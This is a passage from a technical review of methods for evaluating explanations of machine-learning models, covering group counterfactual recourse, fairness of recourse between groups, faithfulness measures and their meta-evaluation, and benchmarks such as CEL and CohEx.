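Effectiveness is 100 per cent, but the third applicant ends up with a 70-hour week, which few real people work. A rise in hourly pay from 15 to 17 would have been enough. The shared action suits the typical member, but it moves someone who already works unusually long hours even further from the rest of the data. Members far from the decision boundary make the problem worse because, as *Unifying Perspectives* points out, a single change for everyone depends on the farthest case, so all the others have to change more than they need to.

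A changed case is plausible if it resembles real data. Furman and colleagues estimate how common cases like *x′* are among those with the desired outcome, and require this density to exceed a threshold. They set the threshold at the lower quartile of the training data, so about a quarter of real cases would fail the same test. A simpler measure is the average distance from the changed case to its nearest neighbours in the data. For a group, the average can obscure a failure like the third applicant's, so it is better to report the share of members whose decision reverses and whose new case is also plausible, which here is two thirds.

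A change is feasible if a person could make it, so a recommendation to become younger or change race fails. FACEGroup checks both properties with a graph in which each point is a real case. It links one case to another only if the change is feasible and small, and a person's possible targets are the cases they can reach through a chain of such links. When Fragkathoulas and colleagues applied this test to other methods' counterfactuals on the Adult dataset, only 16 per cent of those from AReS and 0.2 per cent of those from GLOBE-CE had any feasible link. With only the limit on step size, the figures rose to 52 per cent for AReS and 85 per cent for GLOBE-CE, so the rules about what people can change caused most of GLOBE-CE's failures but less than half of AReS's.

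FACEGroup scored 100 per cent in every row of this comparison, but that is almost guaranteed because it picks its targets from the same graph. The comparison usefully shows that other methods often ignore realistic limits, but it does not test FACEGroup independently. FACEGroup's published formula for the links also multiplies their weight by the density of the data, which penalises paths through common cases. This is the opposite of the stated aim, so the software presumably uses density differently.

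### The price of sharing

People who each get their own counterfactual can always do at least as well as they would by choosing from a short list. Fragkathoulas and colleagues measured the difference by comparing FACEGroup with FACE, which searches the same kind of graph for each person separately. FACE had the lowest costs. FACEGroup came close on the German credit and home-equity data, but the gap was wider on Adult. They calculated both methods' costs for only the people FACEGroup's list covered, so neither method's costs could be lower just because it covered easier cases.

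Comparing the average costs of individual and shared recommendations helps someone decide whether the shared ones are worthwhile. If individual advice has an average cost of 3 and a list of four actions has an average cost of 3.3, the list is a good summary. If the list's average cost is 9, the group probably has too little in common for shared advice.

### The CEL benchmark

Most papers on group counterfactuals test their own method on their own choice of data, models and cost function. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods under the same conditions, using a library of 18 datasets. Ten of the methods explain single predictions, and the other four are AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and the rule-based T-CREx. The paper measures effectiveness by validity, the share of counterfactuals that produce the desired prediction.

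AReS reached a validity of only 0.17 on Adult. GLANCE had high validity throughout, close to that of the methods for single predictions, but its changes led to less typical cases than theirs. T-CREx produced closer and more plausible changes than GLANCE, but with very low success rates. Its changes may look better only because the few cases it solves are the easy ones. Comparing the two methods only on people whom both help would show whether this is so.

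These rankings depend heavily on the set-up. AReS helped 6 to 12 per cent of people on Adult in the GLANCE paper, which allowed four actions, and 17 per cent in CEL. In the FACEGroup paper, which allowed up to 20 rules and set no feasibility limits, AReS covered at least 70 per cent on every dataset. GLANCE also did poorly in a comparison of global methods in *Unifying Perspectives*, where it changed the prediction for only 30 per cent of handwritten digits and GLOBE-CE changed none.

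CEL may also have tested a different version of GLANCE. Furman and colleagues describe it as scaling a shared direction for each person, whereas the original paper defines actions as fixed changes. Scaling would make high validity easier to reach. CEL also averages its results over a logistic regression and a neural network, although the same method can perform very differently on the two. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods for individual recommendations. One of them, LARR, reversed every decision of a linear model on the COMPAS data but none of a neural network's.

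*Recourse Bench* includes no group methods, but its test of lasting validity would suit them well. Ahmed and colleagues generated recommendations for a model trained on German credit data, then checked them against a model trained on a later, corrected version of the data. For a neural network, three of the methods produced recommendations that worked for everyone at first. With the second model, their success rates were 100, 76 and 70 per cent, although all three methods were designed to withstand such changes. A bank that gives the same advice to thousands of people should run this test before publishing the advice, since retraining the model could make it wrong for many of them at once.

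### Fairness between groups

A recommendation can work well for men and badly for women, even if both have the same rejection rate. The usual check compares the average effort, or "cost", required in each group, but FACTS shows how one person can distort that average. In an example with two groups of five employees, reaching a promotion takes an average effort of 2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, which suggests a bias against the second. But one employee who needs 6 raises the second group's average. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, 80 per cent of the second group can succeed and only 60 per cent of the first.

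The choice between individual and shared actions also matters here. In another part of the example, both groups face the same individual costs, but one needs higher-value projects and the other needs to work faster. A productivity course would reverse the decision for two thirds of one group and nobody in the other.

FACTS therefore compares groups in several ways, including the share that can succeed, the share that can do so within a budget, the cost of reaching a given share, and the number of actions that work for enough people. The verdict can depend heavily on which measure and threshold are used, as the results on Adult show. Among people aged 41 to 50 who work in sales, moving to an executive or managerial job would change the prediction for 40 per cent of men, while no action would do so for even 30 per cent of women. This subgroup has the highest unfairness score of all at a threshold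 of 30 per cent, but FACTS rates it as fair at 70 per cent because no action works for that share of either sex.

Thresholds can also exaggerate small differences. For one subgroup of unmarried people, FACTS gives an infinite unfairness score against men because one action works for 70.49 per cent of women and none works for 70 per cent of men. The difference in effectiveness is only 11 percentage points. The women's figure matches 43 out of 61, so if the action had worked for one fewer woman, the score would have been zero. The action is to get married, which a bank could hardly recommend, and Kavouras and colleagues themselves ask whether suggesting a change of marital status is ethical.

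FACTS compares whole curves of effectiveness against budget using a statistical test that allows for group size. With 100 people in each group and a 5 per cent significance level, the largest gap between the curves has to exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant. FACTS calls the model fair if the gap is smaller, but with few people this only means that chance could explain the gap.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports an argument that evaluators should consider the costs rejected people face together with differences in the predictions. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 men, who then face an average cost of 3, and 40 of 100 women, who face an average cost of 2. The average cost is lower for the rejected women, but their total cost is higher, at 80 compared with 60 for the men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes work showing that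 recommendations can impose unequal costs on two groups even when the model is counterfactually fair, meaning that a person's prediction would be the same if they had belonged to the other group.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) build fairness into the search for actions instead of checking it afterwards. They use reinforcement learning, training a program by trial and error and rewarding it for helping many people and for helping two protected groups equally. On data about Alzheimer's disease, letting each person choose the best action from a small set helped 87 per cent of one sex and 83 per cent of the other. Requiring an equal number of widely effective actions for both sexes reduced the gap from 4 points to 0.5, but the success rates fell to 61.6 and 61.1 per cent. Both sexes were worse off, so an evaluation should report the success rates along with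 the gap.

Some of the recommended changes in that experiment were to scores on clinical tests, including a test of memory and thinking. Changing a score may reverse the model's prediction, but it does not improve patients' health or identify anything they should do.

### Differences that the group average hides

Most cost functions treat a given change as equally easy for everyone in a group. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) questions this with a partly simulated set of loan applicants. In one scenario, the researchers gave 90 per cent of white applicants but only 5 per cent of others a favourable profile of what they can change. The paper argues that ignoring such limits may leave some groups with recommendations that do not work for them, and that existing fairness studies would miss this. Because the researchers chose the profiles, the experiment illustrates a possible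 problem but does not show how common it is. An evaluator could start by asking a sample of group members which of the recommended changes they could make. Someone who cares for a relative, for example, may be unable to work extra hours.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues look for hidden differences by dividing each sex into subgroups whose members can reach the same targets. On the Adult dataset, nine counterfactuals covered all the women at a maximum cost of 0.93, and 12 covered all the men at a maximum cost of 1.04. Within each sex, the Black subgroup had the highest maximum cost and needed the most counterfactuals, seven of the nine for women and four of the 12 for men.

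Fragkathoulas and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that men and Black people face greater barriers, but group size could explain much of the difference. The published percentages imply about 65 women and 440 men. A larger group usually needs more counterfactuals to cover everyone, and its most difficult case is likely to be more extreme. The subgroups with the highest burden were also the largest. With a single counterfactual, the method covered a slightly larger share of the men (66 per cent) than of the women (63 per cent). Comparing the women with repeated random samples of 65 men would show how much of the gap remains when the groups are the same size.

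## Judging an explanation when no correct one is known

An evaluator can check a recommended change by running the model again, but can't test the statement "income matters most for applicants under 30" as directly, because there is no correct list of importances to compare it with. The list is missing for more than one reason, and knowing the model better removes only one of them.

### Why there is no answer key

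One reason is that nobody has a readable account of the model. An engineer can print every weight in a neural network, but the weights do not show which applicants the network treats alike. A correct description may still exist, and an evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the explanation method on a simpler model that people can read.

Amoukou and Brunel point to competing definitions of importance, which would remain even if the model were readable. Suppose a model multiplies two features, whose values in one case are 2 and 3. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6, so each could have an importance of 6. SHAP, with zeros as its background, gives each feature 3. The gradient is 3 for the first feature and 2 for the second. All three answers are correct, and knowing more about the model would not settle which one to use.

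Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make the same point about faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Requiring an explanation to describe the model accurately does not settle which inputs to compare, what counts as a match or how to combine the results, so an evaluator has to choose a definition and justify it.

The right division into groups also depends on what people want to do with it. A lawyer who suspects age discrimination needs groups defined by age. An engineer looking for faults needs the groups in which the model behaves strangely, whatever defines them. Even if the model has one explicit rule for employees and another for the self-employed, the lawyer has good reason to divide the applicants by age instead.

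### Models with planted groups

The closest substitute for a known correct explanation is a model that the evaluator writes with groups and effects chosen in advance. The evaluator runs the explanation method on this model and checks whether the method recovers those groups and effects.

*Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) defines precision for a single group as the share of the found region that lies inside the true one, and recall as the share of the true region that the method found. If the planted group is "aged 20 to 30" and the method returns "aged 20 to 35", precision is 10/15 = 67 per cent and recall is 100 per cent. These figures give every year of age the same weight. The evaluator can count people instead, which is more relevant to a bank. If the found group contains 40 applicants and 38 of them are under 30, precision by this count is 95 per cent.

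The Adjusted Rand Index can compare a complete set of groups with the true set. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) uses it for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. In its simplest scenario, the treatment's effect is 4 if one feature is positive and 1 otherwise. The simulations also include a test without any true differences, to check whether a method finds groups that don't exist. Counting the groups is more informative for that test, because the index is 0 for every division of a population that is really one group, whether into two parts or 20.

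Researchers can also plant groups in real data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) created four known groups of chest X-rays by adding a vertical line, a tag, both or neither. The model's accuracy differed between the groups, and an automatic search found all four. Analysts who knew about only one of the two marks would have missed much larger accuracy gaps caused by the other. The study looked for groups in which a model performs badly and did not explain its predictions, but planting groups would also work for evaluating explanations.

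An evaluator should score the groups and the features separately. In Amoukou and Brunel's simplest artificial model, which has two regions, their method R-LOCO identified 96 to 98 per cent of the features in use whether it formed two, four, eight or 20 clusters. Twenty explanations are too many for a model with two regions, but the feature score does not show this. The Adjusted Rand Index would, because it is only about 0.1 when two equal groups are cut into 20 equal pieces.

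Tests with planted groups can mislead in two ways. If the evaluator plants the groups in the data and then trains a model, the model may not learn them, and a method that describes the model correctly will then score lower. Writing the model by hand avoids this problem. Artificial models are also usually tidier than real ones, which is a harder problem to solve.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, show that an explanation method that does better on artificial data can do worse on real data. They turn an explanation into a predictor by drawing a curve of each feature's effect, reading the value off each curve for a new case and adding up the values. The score is the *R*² between these sums and the model's outputs on unseen data. On five artificial datasets with independent features, average effect curves beat SHAP every time, by 0.005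 on average. On 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP won 12 times and led by 0.096.

### Removing features and watching the output

Removal tests work on the real model. If an explanation ranks income first, hiding income should change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual version, the deletion curve, which tracks the prediction as features are hidden, starting with the most important. Hiding income, then savings, then age might lower an applicant's score from 90 to 40, 20 and 10. Hiding them in the opposite order might lower it to 85, 60 and 10. The average height of the curve is 37 for the first order and 65 for the second, so the first ranking is better. An insertion curve starts with every feature hidden and adds the most important ones back first.

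Removal tests can disagree even when they use the same model and hide features in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two removal tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when the model receives only the selected features, so a small value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model receives only the other features, so a large value is good.

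| What the model sees | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Income, savings and debt | 0.9 |
| Income only | 0.8 |
| Savings only | 0.6 |
| Savings and debt | 0.5 |
| Income and debt | 0.3 |

For the explanation "income", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For "savings", the figures are 0.3 and 0.6. Income is the better explanation by sufficiency and savings by comprehensiveness. Neither result is a mistake; they differ because savings matter more when the input also includes the debt.

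A more serious difficulty is that hiding a feature can produce unrealistic inputs, as SHAP's mixed cases do. If the evaluator changes a pensioner's age to 25 but leaves the pension in place, the score may change because the case is bizarre. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises attempts to fix this for images. ROAR retrains the model on images with the pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data. But this tests the retrained model rather than the one that was explained. ROAD instead fills the gaps with plausible values, because the outline of the missing area could itself reveal what the image showed.

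According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the values that remove information most effectively when used to fill the gaps also push images out of the normal range soonest, and using a model to fill in the missing parts did not solve this. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) searched directly for inputs that score well on insertion and obtained high confidence from black images with no content.

A random ranking of the features is a useful control. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and the local method MAPLE had worse average insertion scores than a random ranking. The test filled hidden features with random numbers, so this result alone cannot show whether the explanations were poor or the test just measured how the classifiers reacted to noise.

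For a group-level explanation, the evaluator would hide the feature for every member and average the absolute changes in the output. The replacement values should come from other members of the group, because giving everyone in the group "under 30" the population's average age of 45 would test the model outside the group. Amoukou and Brunel set features to zero in their removal test. Zero is a reasonable value for standardised data, but in unstandardised data a latitude of zero is far outside the range for Californian houses.

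### Controls with random or shuffled parts

Control tests check whether a good score depends on the explanation. In one test, the evaluator gives the model random weights, or retrains it on shuffled outcomes, and then explains the new model's predictions. If the explanations hardly change, they must come mainly from the data or the explainer. The groups can stay the same without indicating a problem, because methods that first cluster similar cases form the same groups for every model.

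Another control is to shuffle the group labels. The bank in the earlier fidelity example explained scores as "10 plus income" for applicants under 30 and "90 minus debt" for the rest, and tested both explanations on applicants aged 25, 28, 45 and 60. The error was 8.7 points, compared with 12.1 for guessing the average score. There are six ways to assign two of the four applicants to each explanation.

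| Applicants given "10 plus income" | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| 25 and 60 | 3.5 |
| 25 and 45 | 7.8 |
| 25 and 28 (the real groups) | 8.7 |
| 45 and 60 | 18.0 |
| 28 and 60 | 18.4 |
| 28 and 45 | 19.7 |

This small sample gives no evidence that age is the right way to divide the applicants. Swapping the two explanations doubles the error to 18.0, but two of the other five assignments predict the scores better than the real groups do. With hundreds of applicants, the evaluator would draw a thousand random assignments and count how many predict the scores as well as the real groups do.

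Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the explanations themselves. They kept all the effects on a feature's effect curve but assigned them to the wrong feature values, so the effect of an income of 20,000 might be shown for an income of 80,000.

| Explanation method | *R*², intact | *R*², shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Average effect curves | 0.70 | −0.65 |
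| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

A negative *R*² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average, so the score clearly depends on what the explanation contains. The size of the drop in score is harder to interpret, because LIME's curves are flatter than the others and a flat curve lowers the score less when it is wrong.

They also tested a predictor that used no explanation. It combined the model's average outputs for each range of a feature's values. With fitted weights for all methods, it reached an *R*² of 0.78, while the three explanation methods in that comparison reached 0.81 to 0.82. The explanations therefore added only about 0.03 to 0.04, and for accumulated local effects the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.08).

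Shuffling SHAP values can show that a test's score does not depend on the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new case by adding up the SHAP values of each nearby case and averaging the totals. Each case's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that case, measured from a fixed baseline, so this method only averages the model's outputs for the neighbours. Attributions of +5 and −2 give the same prediction as invented ones of +1 and +2, and shuffling the values within each case leaves the score unchanged.

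### Agreement between methods

Explanations can seem trustworthy when several methods agree, but disagreement doesn't show that any method is wrong, for the reason given earlier about definitions. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, note that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and can be expected to differ even when both are faithful. Users still find the conflict confusing, and a company that wants to defend an unfair decision can pick the explanation that suits it.

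GRANITE, the framework of Herbinger and colleagues, searches for groups within which the methods agree. It traces disagreement between attributions of the same general type to two sources. The first is how a method treats interactions between features. A method can count only a feature's average effect on its own, also include all its effects in combination with other features, or, like SHAP, divide the combined effects among the features involved. The second is dependence between features. Some methods fill in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, while others use only values consistent with them.

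Both sources appear in this model:

*f* = 3·*X*₁·*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2·*X*₄.

*X*₁ follows a bell curve around 0, and *X*₂ and *X*₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. *X*₄ follows a bell curve around *X*₃, so the two tend to rise together. In one example case, *X*₁ = 2, *X*₂ = 1, *X*₃ = 1 and *X*₄ = 2.

| Attribution | Compared with all cases | Compared with cases where *X*₂ = *X*₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
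| *X*₁, by itself | 0 | 6 |
| *X*₁, interaction shared out (SHAP) | 3 | 6 |
| *X*₁, whole interaction included | 6 | 6 |
| *X*₄, ignoring dependence | 4 | 2 |
| *X*₄, allowing for dependence | 4.96 | 2 |

On its own, *X*₁ has no effect on average, because it raises the output when *X*₂ is 1 and lowers it equally when *X*₂ is −1. Once *X*₂ is fixed, there is no effect left to share between the two, and all three methods give 6. For *X*₄, the extra 0.96 arises because a value of 2 makes it very likely that *X*₃ is 1, which also raises the output. Fixing *X*₃ removes this extra amount, and the methods then agree on 2, which none of them gave before. They now compare *X*₄ with its average among cases where *X*₃ = 1, which is 1 instead of 0, so the agreed figure is not a compromise between the earlier ones.

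The measure of disagreement within a region Ω is

disagreement(Ω) = E[Σᵢ ℓ(*φ*₁(*i*) − *φ*₂(*i*))],

where *φ*₁(*i*) and *φ*₂(*i*) are two methods' attributions for feature *i*, both computed with the region's own cases as background. The function ℓ can be the square or the absolute value, and E is the average over the region's cases. Between the first and third rows of the table, the squared disagreement for *X*₁ averages 9 over all cases. It is also 9 for *X*₂, which gives a total of 18. Splitting the cases by *X*₂ reduces it to 0.

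GRANITE grows a decision tree to find such splits. For each candidate split, it recomputes both explanations on each side and measures the disagreement that remains. It stops at a chosen depth or when a region would become too small, and it undoes splits that reduce the disagreement too little. The published objective adds up the regions' averages without weighting them by size, so a region of 20 cases can count as much as one of 900. An evaluator who compares different sets of regions should weight each region by its share of the cases.

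Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals. They used training data to find the regions and test data to measure disagreement. The table gives the share of the initial disagreement that remained when they explained a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees. A tree of depth three has at most eight regions.

| Methods compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
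|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and average effect curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Average curves, with and without dependence | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Feature importance, with and without dependence | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. Much of the first kind of disagreement came from mixing working days and days off, the same interaction that Effector found. The ranking of features also changed in some regions. Temperature mattered more than the year on days off, except early in the morning, and the year mattered more on working days.

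### From agreement to correctness

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods treat dependence in the same way, any difference between their results consists entirely of interactions. If individual and average effect curves coincide throughout a group, the model has no interactions there, and a reader can add up the effects of the features. However, REPID's homogeneity loss already measures this property of the model. A remaining disagreement of 4 per cent corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.96, so the two figures should not count as separate evidence.

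Agreement between methods in general is much weaker evidence, since they can share an error. SHAP and LIME both assign importance to features that a model does not use in a given case, such as an employee's savings in the lender example. If both rank savings second, they agree but are both wrong. Methods that query the model with the same unrealistic combinations of features can also make the same error.

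Small regions make agreement easy, because attributions shrink towards zero when the background is narrow. In a region with one case, they are all 0 and the methods agree perfectly. Disagreement also falls sharply in larger regions, even when there are no natural groups to find. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that are evenly spread between −1 and 1. Its behaviour changes smoothly, so it has no natural groups. Cutting one feature's range in half leaves 25 per cent of the squared disagreement between individual and average effects, four equal regions leave 6 per cent, and eight leave 1.6 per cent. These reductions are larger than those for the bike rentals. The separation of working days from days off is convincing because the two curves have plainly different shapes, which the percentages cannot show.

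A similar doubt applies to *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024), which uses four methods to explain how language models summarise 500 news articles from each of two datasets. Splitting each article into segments by subject and explaining each segment separately significantly reduced the disagreement between methods. One of the paper's measures is the overlap between two methods' lists of most important features. If two methods each pick three sentences at random from a 20-sentence article, they will share 15 per cent of their picks on average, compared with 60 per cent in a five-sentence segment. Shorter texts may therefore produce more agreement even if the explanations are no better. Aswani and Shetty cite earlier doubts about whether agreement is enough to validate a method.

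Disagreement between explanations may be more useful as a prompt to look closer. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows the results of three attribution methods side by side, with rules taken from the model, for each range of a feature's values. Users then check the contradictions against what they know about the subject. Three specialists found the display useful, although the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble relating the rules to the attributions.

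### Testing the measures with damaged explanations

Even when no explanation is known to be correct, an evaluator can deliberately make one worse and check whether a measure gives it a worse score. Testing measures in this way is called meta-evaluation. Selbæk and Hammer took effect curves from four explanation methods and either added increasing amounts of noise, relative to the height of each curve, or shuffled the curves as before. They then recorded how often each measure gave the intact version the better score. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

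| Measure | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| *R*² of the induced predictor | 93% | 96% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 89% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 33% | 34% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation hides random sets of features and checks whether the output changes more when the hidden features have larger attributions. It did slightly, but not significantly, better than Selbæk and Hammer's own measure. Sparseness and complexity reward explanations that concentrate on a few features. Noise often exaggerates some features at random, which can improve both scores, and this is a good reason to treat them only as measures of conciseness.

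Infidelity usually detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two thirds of cases. It changes the input by a small amount *I* and computes

infidelity = E[(*φ*·*I* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²],

which treats an attribution as a slope. SHAP values are not slopes. In the credit model that adds half a point per year, applicants aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 have attributions for age of −7.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +7.5. For a change of one year, the true difference is 0.5, so the squared errors are 64, 9, 4 and 49, with an average of 31.5. Reversing the four attributions, so that youth seems to raise the score, gives the same average. This shows how infidelity can overlook shuffling, but not why it so often preferred the shuffled version.

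Passing the test does not prove that a measure captures faithfulness either. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and does not compare the explanation with the model's output. It did well on the test because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, but it would also have given a good score to a smooth curve that slopes the wrong way.

That kind of error is a danger for group-level explanations. Suppose a programming mistake reverses the sign of every attribution, so that income appears to lower scores when it raises them. The distances between members' attributions would stay the same, and so would CohEx's homogeneity loss and the groups themselves. The losses for locality and stability would not change either, because they compare one reversed explanation with another. All five properties on Meng and colleagues' list would look as good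 as before. Selbæk and Hammer found such a mistake while writing their code. For numerical predictions, the standard LIME software stores its coefficients in two places with opposite signs, and the obvious choice is the wrong one. They now check for this mistake by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature. A fidelity test would also reveal it.

### Whether the measures rank explanations alike

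If several measures captured the same property, they should rank explanations in roughly the same order. Selbæk and Hammer ranked four explanation methods on the same data and model, and compared their own measure's ranking with those of five others. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity. For max-sensitivity, sparseness and complexity, it was at most 0.04.

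*DocXEval* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that read documents as both text and images. One faithfulness measure correlated with several others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two did not correlate with any of the rest. The faithfulness measures did not agree closely enough in either study to replace one another. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the measures could disagree without any of them being defective, since each may test a different claim about the model. The damage test is still necessary because some measures fail to test the claim they are supposed to.

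*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithMATE, which trains a language model to do well on one faithfulness measure and checks whether its scores on others improve too. The explanations are chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The model produces several chains for each question, and the training favours the one that scores best on the chosen measure.

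Four of the six measures change the chain of reasoning and check how the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistake inserts an error, and Filler Token replaces the text with meaningless symbols. If the answer depends on the reasoning, these three changes should make it less likely. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer. A fifth measure compares the words of the question that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer. Sun and colleagues call these five measures contextual. The sixth, which they call parametric, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. The experiments covered three models and two sets of questions, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

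| Trained on | Tested on | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One measure that alters the chain | Another such measure, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One measure that alters the chain | Another such measure, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| One measure that alters the chain | Unlearning, both sets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Contextual measures, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Contextual measures, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

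If training on one measure did not affect the others, scores on the others would still improve by chance in about half of the settings. They improved more often than that, but between measures that alter the chain, they failed to improve about a third of the time. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 settings. A model that learns to react to every change in its reasoning may also react to harmless rewording, which could explain the drop.

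The counts also hide large differences in the size of the gains. On OpenBookQA, training on Filler Token brought 83 per cent of the improvement in the unlearning score that direct training achieved, while training on Adding Mistake brought only about a fifth. Shared gains do not prove greater faithfulness either. Three of the measures give a higher score to a model that depends more on the text before its answer, so all three could rise for that reason alone. Sun and colleagues say that no gold standard exists and that they did not set out to validate the measures.

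FaithMATE applies only to single explanations, since each chain of thought accounts for one answer. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis and the comparison in *DocXEval* also concern explanations of single predictions, while Selbæk and Hammer's test covers curves for the whole model. None of these results directly covers groups of predictions, so an evaluator would do better to repeat the damage test on groups, by swapping explanations between groups, moving some members to the wrong group or reversing signs.

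Amoukou and Brunel's planted models provide a little direct evidence on groups. In the two-region model, clustering cases by feature importance gave an average variance of 0.002 within clusters, and the resulting explanations identified 97 per cent of the features in use. Clustering by the features themselves gave a variance of 0.012 and identified 89 per cent. The more homogeneous groups therefore had the more accurate explanations. This relationship does not hold in their example where the output is *X*₂ in one region and −*X*₂ in the other. Merging those regions would hardly change the average variance, but it would hide the change in the effect's direction.

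## Choosing between explanations when the measures conflict

An explanation that does well on one measure often does badly on another, so someone has to decide which measure matters more. CohEx's benchmark is a useful example because it scores several methods on the same tasks and none is best on every measure.

### CohEx's benchmark

Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with VINE, their adapted version of REPID, and one-pass clustering, which is CohEx without the recomputed attributions. On two of the three tasks they also combined VINE and REPID with GALE's reweighting, which does not work for numerical predictions. The tasks were:

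- **Patients:** the small decision tree from the patient example, with LIME as the base explainer.
- **Bike rentals:** a boosted-tree model predicts hourly rentals with an *R*² of 0.945, with SHAP as the base explainer.
- **Digits:** the network for handwritten digits, which is 94 per cent accurate, with explanations for the 200 images of sevens and nines. The base explainer is DeepLIFT, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

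The benchmark checks whether the groups are disjoint. It also scores homogeneity, locality, how stable the groups are across reruns, and how stable their explanations are when each group gains a random case. These are the results for bike rentals, with four groups per method and the variation between runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Homogeneity error | Locality error | Group stability | Change after adding a case |
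|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 3.60 ± 0.40 | 80% ± 18% | 3.08 ± 0.59 |
| REPID | 1.16 ± 0.00 | 2.53 ± 0.01 | 100% ± 0% | 2.11 ± 0.00 |
| One-pass clustering | 0.48 ± 0.12 | 3.19 ± 0.02 | 39% ± 10% | 2.60 ± 0.01 |
| CohEx | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 44% ± 14% | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

CohEx has by far the lowest locality error, and its homogeneity error is just over a quarter of REPID's. But an analyst who runs CohEx twice will get noticeably different groups, while REPID returns the same ones every time. Meng and colleagues attribute the variation in CohEx's groups to the trial and error in its search and leave the problem for future work.

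Sometimes a single step causes the conflict. On the patient data, adding GALE to VINE cut the homogeneity error from 0.0011 to 0.0006 but raised the locality error from 0.027 to 0.101, because GALE smooths the attributions over the whole dataset.

### The ranking depends on the base explainer

In the extended version of their paper, Meng and colleagues repeat two of the tasks with the other base explainer. This table compares REPID and CohEx in the four remaining settings.

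| Task and base explainer | Homogeneity error (REPID / CohEx) | Locality error (REPID / CohEx) | Group stability (REPID / CohEx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, LIME | 0.0012 / 0.0006 | 0.030 / 0.005 | 47% / 41% |
| Patients, SHAP | 0.0000 / 0.0091 | 0.55 / 0.13 | 100% / 39% |
| Bike rentals, LIME | 0.075 / 0.059 | 0.36 / 0.15 | 2% / 0% |
| Digits, DeepLIFT | 1.35 / 1.31 | 0.053 / 0.001 | 100% / 33% |

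CohEx always has lower locality error than REPID, while REPID's groups are always more stable. The homogeneity results are less consistent. On the patient data, CohEx scores better than REPID with LIME but worse with SHAP. REPID, like VINE, can reach a perfect homogeneity score with SHAP on these data because the exact SHAP values can take few distinct forms. If a tree has one threshold for age and one for family history, they can form at most four different lists, one for each combination of results from the two thresholds, so four groups can match them exactly. Some of those groups shared an explanation, so readers got fewer than four distinct explanations.

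With LIME on the bike data, no method's groups recurred more than expected by chance. Differences in homogeneity hardly matter there, because a second run would give the reader different groups. CohEx scored 0.059 ± 0.047 on homogeneity and REPID scored 0.075 ± 0.002, so CohEx's lead is small compared with its own variation. On the digits, CohEx's lead was 0.035, but its error varied by 0.30 between runs. If its results follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of CohEx's runs would do worse than REPID.

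### What the benchmark leaves open

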